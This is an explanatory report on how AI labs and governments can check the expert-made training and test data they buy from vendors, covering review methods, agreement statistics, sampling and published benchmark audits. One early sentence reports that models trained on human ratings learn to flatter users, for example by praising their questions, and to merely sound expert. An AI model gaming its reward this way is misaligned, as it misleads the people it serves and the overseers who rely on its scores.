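# Can AI labs and governments check training and test data themselves, or must they rely on outside firms?

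## What is data verification, and who does it?

Data verification means checking the material that developers use to train and test AI models. Checkers assess whether each item is correct, follows the instructions given to its maker, and teaches or measures what the buyer intended. For example, a sample answer to a tax question may contain an arithmetic error or use last year's rates. It may also be entirely correct, but the question is so easy that a model learns nothing from it. Somebody who does not know tax will probably miss the outdated rates.

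Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), need large amounts of this material and buy most of it from data vendors. Vendors recruit people and sell either the material those people produce or their hours of work. More and more of these people are domain experts, who have professional or research knowledge of a field such as medicine, law, banking or mathematics. Vendors also do much of the checking, before they deliver anything to a lab. Whether a lab or a government could manage without vendors therefore depends on exactly what vendors do.

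Data verification here means checking whether data is correct. It differs from proving to an outsider, such as a regulator, which data a developer trained a model on. A developer could prove that its list of training data is complete even if the data is full of wrong answers, or it could check every item carefully without showing anyone the list.

### Why post-training needs human judgement

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. This teaches it a great deal, but few web pages are good replies to a request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed that predicting the next piece of text on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The remedy they developed at OpenAI is an early example of post-training, the later stage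 in which examples, ratings and practice tasks shape a model's behaviour.

The researchers hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote answers that showed the desired behaviour, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. They then trained GPT-3 further by trial and error, using the reward model's predictions as the score. The contractors preferred the answers of a resulting version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training used only about 13,000 prompts for the written answers and 33,000 for the rankings.

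A small amount of human judgement changed the model's behaviour a great deal, so errors in that judgement matter. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

Ratings were a crude signal, though. According to *Feeding the machine*, The Verge's late-2025 report on the data business, models learn easy tricks from ratings, such as praising the user's question, and when experts do the rating, the answers often just sound more expert. Mathematics and programming helped avoid this problem because code can automatically check whether an answer is right. A model can then attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed.

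Most professional work has no such check. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the journalist Josh Dzieza's reporting on data workers, points out that no objective test can settle whether a financial analysis is good, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what good work consists of. Labs can't simply collect this knowledge from the web. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the industry from the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), public pages don't fully record the choices a lawyer makes when revising a contract, so people who have done the work have to reconstruct them.

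### What labs buy

Labs buy five products: worked answers, preference ratings, rubrics, training environments and test questions.

A worked answer is a prompt paired with the response an expert considers ideal. People in the trade also call it a golden output, and the model learns by imitating the response. Some customers also ask for a reasoning trace, in which the expert explains each step towards the answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

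A preference rating records which of two or more answers a person finds best. One comparison of answers to ordinary questions took about ten minutes in *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions using a web browser. Professional work takes longer to compare. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), people from 44 occupations compared finished work such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

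A rubric is a list of separate criteria for scoring an answer. OpenAI published examples with a medical benchmark (a standard set of test questions). In one, about an unresponsive neighbour, a model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and there are 16 further criteria. Rubric writers told The Verge that one rubric can easily take ten hours or more, and people in the industry said that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands for a single training run. People disagree about whether rubrics can capture every kind of good work. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the developer Cohere, argued in *Feeding the machine* that this style of training needs one measure of success and works poorly when several values conflict.

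A training environment is a simulated workplace or program in which a model practises tasks and is scored automatically. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at labs and environment companies for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. Each task has a prompt and a grader. One of their examples is a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, which many financiers use to look up data. A model might have to find the five-year growth rate of several companies, and the grader compares its figures with the correct ones. Other environments imitate whole offices. Mercor, a vendor, has teams of professionals act out a company, with their own email, calendars and chat, until they have produced a hundred or more files about, say, a fictional mining firm considering a move into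 data centres.

Test questions can have exactly the same form as training tasks, but the developer keeps them out of training so that the score reflects ability rather than memory. *GDPval* contains 1,320 test questions. When Barber and Denain asked, an employee of one environment company guessed that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one.

### From crowd labels to experts

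People were paid to label data before chatbots existed. In the early 2010s, thousands of people labelled pictures of dogs and cats for pennies on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, producing the large image collections of the period. Developers of self-driving cars then wanted boxes drawn around stop signs and traffic cones, and Scale AI grew by supplying them through its own platform, Remotasks. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which summarises an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, describes Rogelio, a computing teacher in Venezuela. He and his 13-year-old son labelled images of cars and streets after the economic crisis and the pandemic left the family without income. Almost anyone could do this work or check it, since a glance shows whether a box encloses a stop sign.

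That stopped being true when people began asking chatbots for advice. Judging whether medical advice is good takes medical training. Outlier, a newer Scale platform, advertises for American cardiologists to design complex heart cases, review AI-written reports and rank the AI's answers.

Five vendors matter most for what follows. Scale AI moved from labeling data for self-driving cars to chatbot ratings and expert tasks, and Meta took a 49 percent stake in it in June 2025. Surge AI, which the data scientist Edwin Chen funded himself, became the other major supplier of chatbot ratings. Mercor began in 2023 as an automated agency for hiring software engineers overseas, and moved into data after Scale asked it for 1,200 engineers. Turing, another staffing agency, moved into data when OpenAI approached it in 2022. Handshake had run a job site for students and recent graduates since 2014 before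 it opened an AI data business in 2025. Mercor, Turing and Handshake all entered the business with lists of people and no background in data, so labs, and even Scale, were evidently short of access to the right people.

### One task, from order to use

Labs keep their contracts with vendors confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to trace a paid task from start to finish. For a financial analysis task, however, two public accounts describe most of the process, one from the buyer's side and one from a vendor's.

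*OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025, Bloomberg) describes Project Mercury, in which more than 100 former investment bankers wrote prompts and built financial models for OpenAI, covering transactions such as restructurings and stock-market listings. An order of this kind starts with a specification, and Mercury's called for one Excel model a week, with a prompt in simple terms and the industry's usual formatting, down to margin sizes and italics for percentages. An OpenAI spokesperson said that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay its experts. For Mercury, the bankers had to pass a chatbot interview and two tests.

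*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes how 172 investment bankers made a public set of 100 test tasks for the vendor Handshake. Handshake wrote the specification itself, by surveying and interviewing bankers about the work that juniors routinely do. The answers determined the mix of tasks. For instance, 18 value a company from its expected cash flows, and 15 deal with leveraged buyouts (purchases of companies largely with borrowed money) and related credit models. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook, because every task can be correct even when the mix misrepresents the job.

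One banker then writes the task, basing it on a job they once did at a bank and wording the request much as a senior colleague did at the time. For a leveraged buyout, the banker builds the entire workbook, with projections, financing, cash flows and returns, from the same files and data sources that the AI model will have. Handshake also runs an AI agent on the request, so that the banker can compare the two results and see what a model gets wrong before writing the rubric.

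Each criterion in the rubric is pass or fail and has a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10, where 1 means nice to have and 10 means critical. One criterion might require that a company's earnings per share in the first year be $2.70, give or take five cents. The score is the percentage of the total weight that comes from passed criteria. A rubric has 150 criteria on average, so a single one has little effect on the score. If the weights add up to 600, a workbook that fails one critical criterion and passes all the others still scores 98.3. Lau and colleagues note that work scoring above 95 can be unfit to send to a client, and they report separately how often a model passes every critical criterion.

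A second, experienced banker reviews the request, files, workbook and rubric, and comments on or edits them. The author revises, and the two continue until both are satisfied. Two more bankers then accept or reject the result, and if either rejects it, the task goes back to the second banker. The bankers worked for over 5,700 hours in all, or about 57 hours for each task in the final set. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), another set of financial tasks, uses a lighter process in which one expert drafts a rubric and a colleague tries it out on all six tasks that will share it. Its 120 tasks took about 1,200 hours, or ten hours each.

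Reviewers look for other problems besides wrong numbers. The review instructions for *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work that drew on 71 experts, also cover whether a task is realistic and feasible, whether the inputs are sufficient, and whether the files reveal the answer. For rubrics, reviewers consider whether the criteria allow other valid solutions. An excellent banker with one favourite method can easily get this wrong.

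Mercury also had a reviewer, and the contractors had to fix any problems this person found before their work went into OpenAI's systems. El Chmouri does not say whether the reviewer worked for a supplier or for OpenAI. This matters because a supplier's reviewer would be checking the supplier's own work, while a reviewer at OpenAI would be deciding whether to accept it.

This decision, the lab's acceptance check, is the least public step. *WebGPT* describes an early example, in which OpenAI's researchers did around 100 comparisons themselves, gave the same ones to every contractor and measured how often the verdicts matched. Researchers and contractors agreed 74 percent of the time, and contractors agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, so the contractors were apparently applying much the same standard as the researchers, although better statistical checks exist. The method worked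 because the researchers could do the task, whereas few of them could build a leveraged buyout model, for example. According to 虎嗅网, labs now also judge a delivery by running ablations, in which they train with and without a given batch and compare the resulting models, and they blacklist suppliers whose data turn out to be bad.

Once accepted, the task goes into a test set or into training, where the model attempts it many times and the grader scores each attempt. If every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from, and the task may be impossible. Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

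### The three parts of the capacity

To do all this itself, a lab or government would need three separate abilities: finding and managing experts, running production, and deciding what to accept.

Finding and managing experts covers recruiting them, testing them, paying them and keeping them at work. Running production means turning a specification into finished items, which takes a different skill from subject expertise. At Handshake, committees of bankers saw very different flaws in the same piece of work, struggled to agree, and wrote inconsistent rubrics for similar tasks. Handshake responded by reorganising the work. It gave the bankers draft criteria from a language model, target weights for each category, and templates in which they only had to fill in the key figures. Deciding what to accept means setting the standard and judging whether a delivery meets it.

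An organisation can do each of these itself or buy it separately, and OpenAI has long done so. For *WebGPT* it found contractors first on the freelance marketplace Upwork and then through Surge AI, whose workers produced about three quarters of the data. OpenAI wrote the instructions, checked the trial work and measured agreement itself. For Mercury it also paid outsiders to manage the experts. Sellers are dividing up the work too. Early vendors such as Scale, Surge and Mercor did several jobs at once, but AI Engineer (2026), reporting a talk at its own conference, describes a market in which specialists can compete separately in finding people, building environments, designing the scoring and running evaluations.

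Opinions differ on which part of a vendor's work is hardest to replace. One founder told Barber and Denain that vendors mainly add people, because they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. Another said that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. Both may well be right, since the first was talking about speed and the second about quality. A buyer that also leaves acceptance to the vendor has only the vendor's word that the data is good. A lab with no bankers on staff can pay a vendor to find bankers and produce the data, but it still needs someone on its own side who can tell a sound buyout model from one that only looks sound.

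## How can a buyer tell whether expert data are right?

A lab that receives 5,000 worked tax questions can't redo them all, since that would cost about as much as writing them did. It has to rely on cheaper checks, such as how the workers do on questions it already knows the answers to, how often they agree with each other, what a second expert finds in a sample, and whether a model improves after training on the data. These checks catch carelessness fairly well but are bad at catching an error that everybody involved shares, because it looks the same as a correct answer.

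### Gold items

A gold item is a task with a known answer that a buyer or vendor mixes into the ordinary work without telling the worker. The worker's score on gold items is used to estimate their accuracy on everything else. This suits crowd work because a gold item about a stop sign costs almost nothing to make, and someone who labels a thousand images a day can easily do fifty gold items among them.

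Experts complete far fewer items, so estimates of their accuracy are much rougher. If a doctor gets 18 of 20 gold items right, the best guess is 90 percent accuracy, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent. With a range that wide, a buyer could hardly tell a mediocre doctor from an excellent one. Narrowing the margin to three points either way takes almost 400 items, or about 64 hours of paid work if each item is a ten-minute comparison like those in *WebGPT*. That many items is not feasible for tasks like those of Handshake's bankers, which took 57 hours each.

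The answer key for gold items can be wrong too. If it uses last year's tax rates, the buyer marks down the workers who know this year's. People who write gold items also tend to pick questions with clear answers, so scores on these items probably overstate accuracy on difficult cases. Workers who learn to recognise gold items can also take extra care over them.

Buyers can test reviewers in a similar way. They take correct items, plant mistakes in some of them (such as an outdated rate or a misplaced minus sign), and count how many the reviewer finds. This gives the reviewer's miss rate, which a buyer needs to decide how many items to sample. This rate covers only the kinds of mistake the buyer thought to plant.

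### Agreement between two markers

Double marking needs no answer key. Two experts judge the same items separately, and the buyer compares their verdicts. The simplest measure is the percentage on which they agree, but this can be very misleading when most items are fine. Suppose that two doctors each mark the same 100 medical answers as sound or flawed:

| | Second doctor: sound | Second doctor: flawed | Total |
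|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: sound | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| First doctor: flawed | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 answers, which seems good. But two people who call nearly everything sound will agree most of the time even if they mark at random. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that allows for this, now called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

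Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each marker uses each verdict. In the table, pₒ is 0.88. The chance that both say "sound" is 0.92 × 0.90, the chance that both say "flawed" is 0.08 × 0.10, and the sum, pₑ, is 0.836. Kappa is therefore 0.044 / 0.164, or about 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Kappa is low because both doctors found a flaw in only three of the 15 answers in which at least one of them did.

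Kappa depends on how common flaws are, as well as on the markers. If each doctor had called half the answers flawed and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would have been 0.76. A buyer therefore can't compare the kappas of two batches without looking at the tables they were calculated from. The contractors in *WebGPT* agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, which would give a kappa of about 0.46 if there were no ties and each answer in a pair was equally likely to win.

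A low kappa can mean that a marker is careless, that the instructions are vague, or that good experts really do disagree, as Handshake's bankers did about the flaws in a piece of work. The buyer has to read the disputed items to find out which. A high kappa shows only that the markers are consistent. Two doctors who learned an outdated dose from the same textbook will agree on it, and training all markers on one rulebook raises agreement even if the rulebook is wrong.

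### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A buyer can't use kappa to decide which of two disagreeing markers is right. More markers help, but if the buyer goes with the majority, two weak markers can outvote a strong one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a better method, designed with medical records in mind, where several clinicians may record different things about the same patient and nobody knows the truth.

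The calculation starts with a guess about whether each item is sound or flawed, usually the majority verdict. It treats these guesses as true to estimate how often each marker correctly identifies sound items and how often they correctly identify flawed ones. It then recalculates the probability that each item is flawed, giving more weight to markers with better records. The new probabilities are used to update the records, and both steps repeat until the numbers settle.

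In the second step, the probability that an item is flawed is proportional to the overall share of flawed items, multiplied by each marker's chance of giving the mark they gave if the item were flawed. Suppose half of all items are flawed, Anna is right 95 percent of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60 percent of the time. Anna calls an item flawed and the other two call it sound. If it is flawed, the chance of these three marks is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.152. If it is sound, the chance is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.018. The probability that the item is flawed is therefore 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or about 89 percent, although the majority called it sound.

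Multiplying the chances in this way is correct only if the markers make their mistakes independently. If Ben and Carl both follow a guideline that their profession has since abandoned, they will keep agreeing with each other. The calculation then gives them good records and gives Anna, who is right, a bad one. More data makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The method also needs at least three markers who have marked many of the same items. Ratings can meet that condition, but a workbook that takes a week to build and has one author and two or three reviewers does not.

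### Review in layers

For long tasks, vendors mostly rely on review by a second expert and often a third, as Handshake did. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss different errors. If each reviewer misses 30 percent of errors and their misses are independent, two reviewers should miss 9 percent and three should miss under 3 percent. But suppose that 20 of every 100 errors are of a kind that no reviewer in the pool recognises, and that each reviewer also misses ten of the other 80 at random. One reviewer still misses 30 errors, but two miss about 21 and three miss about 20. The third reviewer costs as much as the first and finds only about one more error. A buyer would do better to look for a reviewer who trained elsewhere or works in a different kind of firm.

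*VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered quality-control process in unusual detail. The benchmark, from the chip maker NVIDIA and Clemson University, tests how well models understand footage from fixed cameras in places such as warehouses and highways. It was annotated by trained professionals, not crowd workers. The annotators train for months, and only the top 10 percent work on benchmark data. Before production starts, the team spends up to two months settling the rules for each kind of task. A second expert reviews every annotation, and a third then audits a random 10 percent.

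The second experts accepted 98 percent of annotations on first review and 99.43 percent after revision. Accuracy could be lower than these acceptance rates. If 4 percent of the annotations were wrong and the reviewers noticed half of the errors, they would still accept 98 percent. Reviewers may also be inclined to agree with an answer they have already seen. A buyer can reduce that problem by having reviewers do some items from scratch before seeing the author's version, though this takes much longer.

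A buyer should still want this sort of documentation, because it shows what the vendor did and who did it. Researchers often publish a datasheet with their data, describing its purpose, contents and collection. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) objects that datasheets are largely open-ended descriptions and do not measure quality. It proposes scoring datasets on ten dimensions, including the annotators and the quality assurance. Those scores would make it easier to compare two vendors' processes, but a buyer would still have to check some of the answers to learn how many are wrong.

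### How many items must a buyer check?

Acceptance sampling means checking a random part of a delivery to decide whether to accept the whole. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than 2 percent of the items are wrong, a buyer must check at least 149 random items and find no errors. If 2 percent were wrong, the probability that *n* random items were all right would be 0.98 to the power of *n*, which first falls below 0.05 when *n* is 149.

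For large deliveries, a buyer has to check the same number of items whether the vendor has sent 5,000 or 500,000, so sampling saves a big buyer a lot of work. It saves much less on small sets. For a set of 100 tasks, like the one Handshake's bankers made, a buyer would have to check 78 and find them all correct to have the same confidence that at most one is wrong.

This assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker misses 30 percent of them, a delivery with 2 percent wrong items appears to have only 1.4 percent, and the buyer needs 213 clean items. The number rises quickly as the checker gets worse:

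| Share of errors the checker notices | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 149 |
| 70 percent | 213 |
| 50 percent | 299 |
| 20 percent | 748 |
| 0 percent | no number is enough |

The checker must be nearly as expert as the author. A generalist who notices one error in five has to check five times as many items as a perfect checker to find the same number of errors, so hiring a specialist would probably be cheaper. The vendor's own reviewers have usually removed the easy errors before delivery, so at least one expert has already missed the ones that remain. But anyone careful can notice a missing file, a total that doesn't add up or a request that contradicts its attachment. Checking a calculation is also often easier than devising it, though a checker can confirm the arithmetic without noticing that the tax rate is outdated.

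The rule is also hard on vendors, because the buyer would reject most deliveries that are good enough. A delivery with errors in 1 percent of its items, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of producing 149 clean items in a row. Allowing one error helps somewhat but requires a sample of 236 items. In practice, buyer and vendor have to agree beforehand on what counts as an error, since a vendor whose payment depends on the error count will dispute many of the errors the buyer finds.

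The buyer, not the vendor, must draw the sample, and it must be random. The random tenth in *VANTAGE-Bench* meets the second condition. A tenth of the benchmark's 3,342 video annotations is 334 items, and if an auditor who misses no errors found none in them, the overall error rate would very probably be below 0.9 percent. The buyer should also draw some items from every author. If one author out of fifty copies everything from a chatbot, a random sample of 149 items will contain about three of that person's, and a checker might pass all three.

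### A trial training run

Labs can also judge a delivery without asking an expert to read it, by running the ablations that 虎嗅网 describes. A lab trains two copies of a model that differ only in whether they trained on the new data, then compares their scores on held-out questions, which neither copy saw in training. This measures whether the data improve the model, which is what a lab ultimately cares about.

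The effect of one batch is often too small to see. If both copies answer about 60 percent of 500 test questions correctly, chance can produce a six-point gap between them. The lab would need roughly 18,000 questions to distinguish a one-point gap from chance. Comparing the copies question by question and repeating the training from different random starting points both reduce the noise, but the lab must pay for each additional training run.

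Even a clear result from training a model on the data is weak evidence of whether the data are correct. Correct data may have no effect because the model has already learned the material, and faulty data may raise the score by teaching the model to format its answers as expected. If the same experts wrote the training data and the test questions, a model that learns their misconceptions will score higher. When the new data make the model worse, the lab still doesn't know which items to remove. The method also doesn't work for test questions, because nobody is supposed to train on them, so the buyer depends on people to read and check those.

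### What audits of well-known tests have found

Public test sets are the best way to judge how well expert review works, because outsiders can recheck them. Several that had passed it turned out to have a large share of faulty items.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model gets the code and a description of a fault, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having expert engineers review 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and keeping those without serious defects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem independently, and another team confirmed any issue they raised. This review found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent).

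In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read type hints in Python code, and the tests import a function called *get_annotation*. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests also checked features that the description left out. For example, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one. The remaining seven had various other flaws.

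OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts, and impossible problems collect in such a group. The figure for the whole set is therefore lower, and would be 16.4 percent if the other 362 problems were all sound. Some of those may also be flawed, because this selection method catches tests that reject good work but tends to miss tests that accept bad work. When a model passes a lenient test with an incomplete repair, it appears to have solved the problem, so nobody reviews that problem.

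Lenient tests can be very common. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-Bench Pro. The next day *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems from the set. The most common fault was lenient tests, many of which barely checked the function the model was supposed to write.

OpenAI then audited the set itself. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They had to form their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis, which is a good precaution against deferring to it. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, 34.1 percent of the whole set. A parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200.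 OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken task in which the instructions asked for a single space and the hidden test expected two.

Anyone can run tests on code, but readers have to judge the official answers to Humanity's Last Exam by argument and evidence. Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published this set of 2,500 very hard academic questions in 2025. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that have no images. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how one of these agents compared the official answers and their explanations with published research, and how independent experts also assessed them. Peer-reviewed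 papers directly contradicted about 30 percent of the answers and supported about 50 percent. For the other 20 percent, the verdict depended on interpretation.

One of the questions FutureHouse criticised was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have only ever made a few atoms of it, each lasting about a millisecond, and it may not be a gas, since theory predicts a solid. A reviewer who checked only that oganesson is rare and in the right column of the periodic table would approve the question.

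Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. The organisers also accepted only questions that leading models had failed, which raises the share of faulty questions because a model nearly always "fails" a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that 5 percent of submitted questions have wrong official answers, and that models fail all of these but get 90 percent of the sound questions right. Of every 1,000 submitted questions, 95 sound ones and 50 faulty ones would remain, so the share of faulty questions would rise from 5 to 34 percent. Labs that buy only tasks their current model can't do face the same problem, so they need stricter checking than the vendor's overall error rate would suggest.

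In April 2025, about three months before FutureHouse published its audit, Scale AI and its partner removed errors that people had reported through a bug bounty. A bounty evidently doesn't replace a systematic check. *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* records in an update that the makers revised their paper in September 2025 in response to the audit and added checks of their own. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement with the official answers at 15.4 percent overall and at about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The 18 percent rises to 25 if a single dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, which is close to FutureHouse's 29 percent.

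So the two sides disagree more about how many reviewers must object before a question counts as wrong than about the questions themselves. Requiring only one objection catches more real errors but also rejects more sound questions. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5 percent of sound questions, independently of one another, at least one of them will object to about 14 percent. Even if the makers' figure is right and 15 percent of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 85 percent.

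FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers later issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. It is now one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

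### When the expert hands in a chatbot's work

All of these checks assume that a person did the work. To test this, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They recorded the workers' keystrokes, ran the summaries through a program trained to recognise AI text, and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, found a rate of about 30 percent when workers were given no instructions about using one. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

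Those were crowd workers doing small tasks outside their own field, so the percentages don't apply to a lawyer who works for Mercor. The lawyer has a reputation to lose, but also a stronger temptation to use a chatbot, because a rubric can take ten hours to write and a chatbot can draft one in a minute. Today's models also write far better than those of 2023.

Experts can use AI legitimately. Handshake, for example, had its bankers correct criteria that a language model had drafted. The harm arises when a buyer pays for an expert's judgement and gets a language model's output instead. If the data are used for training, the model being trained learns from the output of a similar model, including its mistakes. If they are used in a test, the official answer may be a popular chatbot's answer, which favours that chatbot and related models.

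Copying from chatbots also undermines the other checks. A gold item exposes a worker who copies only if the chatbot gets it wrong. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood tested similar traps in surveys. He built an AI agent that passed 99.8 percent of the standard questions researchers use to catch inattentive participants. Double marking also becomes less reliable, because two reviewers who put the same question to the same model will usually agree. Kappa will then rise, and the Dawid–Skene method will rate both reviewers as reliable. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries written with AI were of high quality but resembled each other, so they are hard to catch by reading one at a time.

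A buyer can ask for the working files and earlier versions, or give the same task to the main chatbots and compare their answers with the one submitted. It can also call the author. Someone who spent several days building a buyout model should be able to explain why the debt falls in the third year, and ten minutes of questions from another banker will probably reveal more than any test of the text.

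## How much of the checking can software and AI models do?

Software already does most of the scoring during training, because a model may attempt a task a hundred times and no lab could pay an expert to score every attempt. It does this in three ways. Exact checks, such as software tests and computer-checked proofs, apply fixed rules. Automatic checkers in training environments examine what a model has done in a simulated workplace, such as whether it put the right amount in the right field. Model graders are AI models that read an answer and score it, usually against a rubric. All three still leave some decisions to people, and model graders, which labs need for most professional work, also make many mistakes.

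### Computer-checked proofs

The strictest check is a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean because a printed version would be too long for anyone to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

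The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function (every input for which the result is zero) has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The kernel can confirm that Alpöge's code proves a certain formal sentence, but not that this sentence expresses the Riemann hypothesis. If the sentence left out the exception for trivial zeros, it would be false and nobody could prove it. An exception that was too broad would be worse, because the sentence might then be easy to prove and still look right.

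People therefore had to check the sentence, which was fairly easy in this case. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* points out that the sentence fits on one line and that Alpöge didn't write it. He took it from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it 16 months before the proof appeared.

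The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release. Their joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), gives four reasons. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's sentence. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two separate tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that sentence, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Using several checkers is sensible because any one may have a bug. Two months earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which shows a bug that made Lean accept a false proof only a few lines long. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

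So a person had to read only one line and the definitions behind it, instead of 17 million lines. A buyer of Lean tasks from a vendor can reduce its reading in the same way, but its own mathematician should read the formal statements, because the vendor usually writes both the statement and the proof.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written solution beside it is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The written proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors.

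They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives, while the closest one in the Lean code requires five and uses a somewhat different argument. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But if a lab buys worked solutions, its model will imitate the written text, which the Lean certificate doesn't cover.

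Most work has no Lean proof, even in mathematics. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, about 42 percent of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated a central argument, and revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Programmers usually rely on tests instead, which cover only the cases somebody thought to try and can require details nobody asked for, as in SWE-bench Verified.

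### Automatic checkers in training environments

A training environment needs software that reacts to the model. In an example from 虎嗅网, a boss writes only that he wants to see someone in Shanghai next week and asks the model to arrange the trip. The model has to search the chats, calendar and email to learn who the person is and when both are free. The vendor must therefore build a mail system, a calendar and a booking system, and fill them with consistent messages. To make these realistic, some vendors buy the internal records of bankrupt companies. One vendor, Humanlaya, wants records from companies that had about 100 employees at their peak.

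When the model sends an email, the simulated office has to change accordingly. The software must restore every message and booking before the next attempt, and keep the data from simultaneous attempts separate. If the environment crashes, the checker may record a failure that wasn't the model's fault. Many vendors still deliver static material, such as a person's recording of one route through the task. A model that takes another route may get no usable response.

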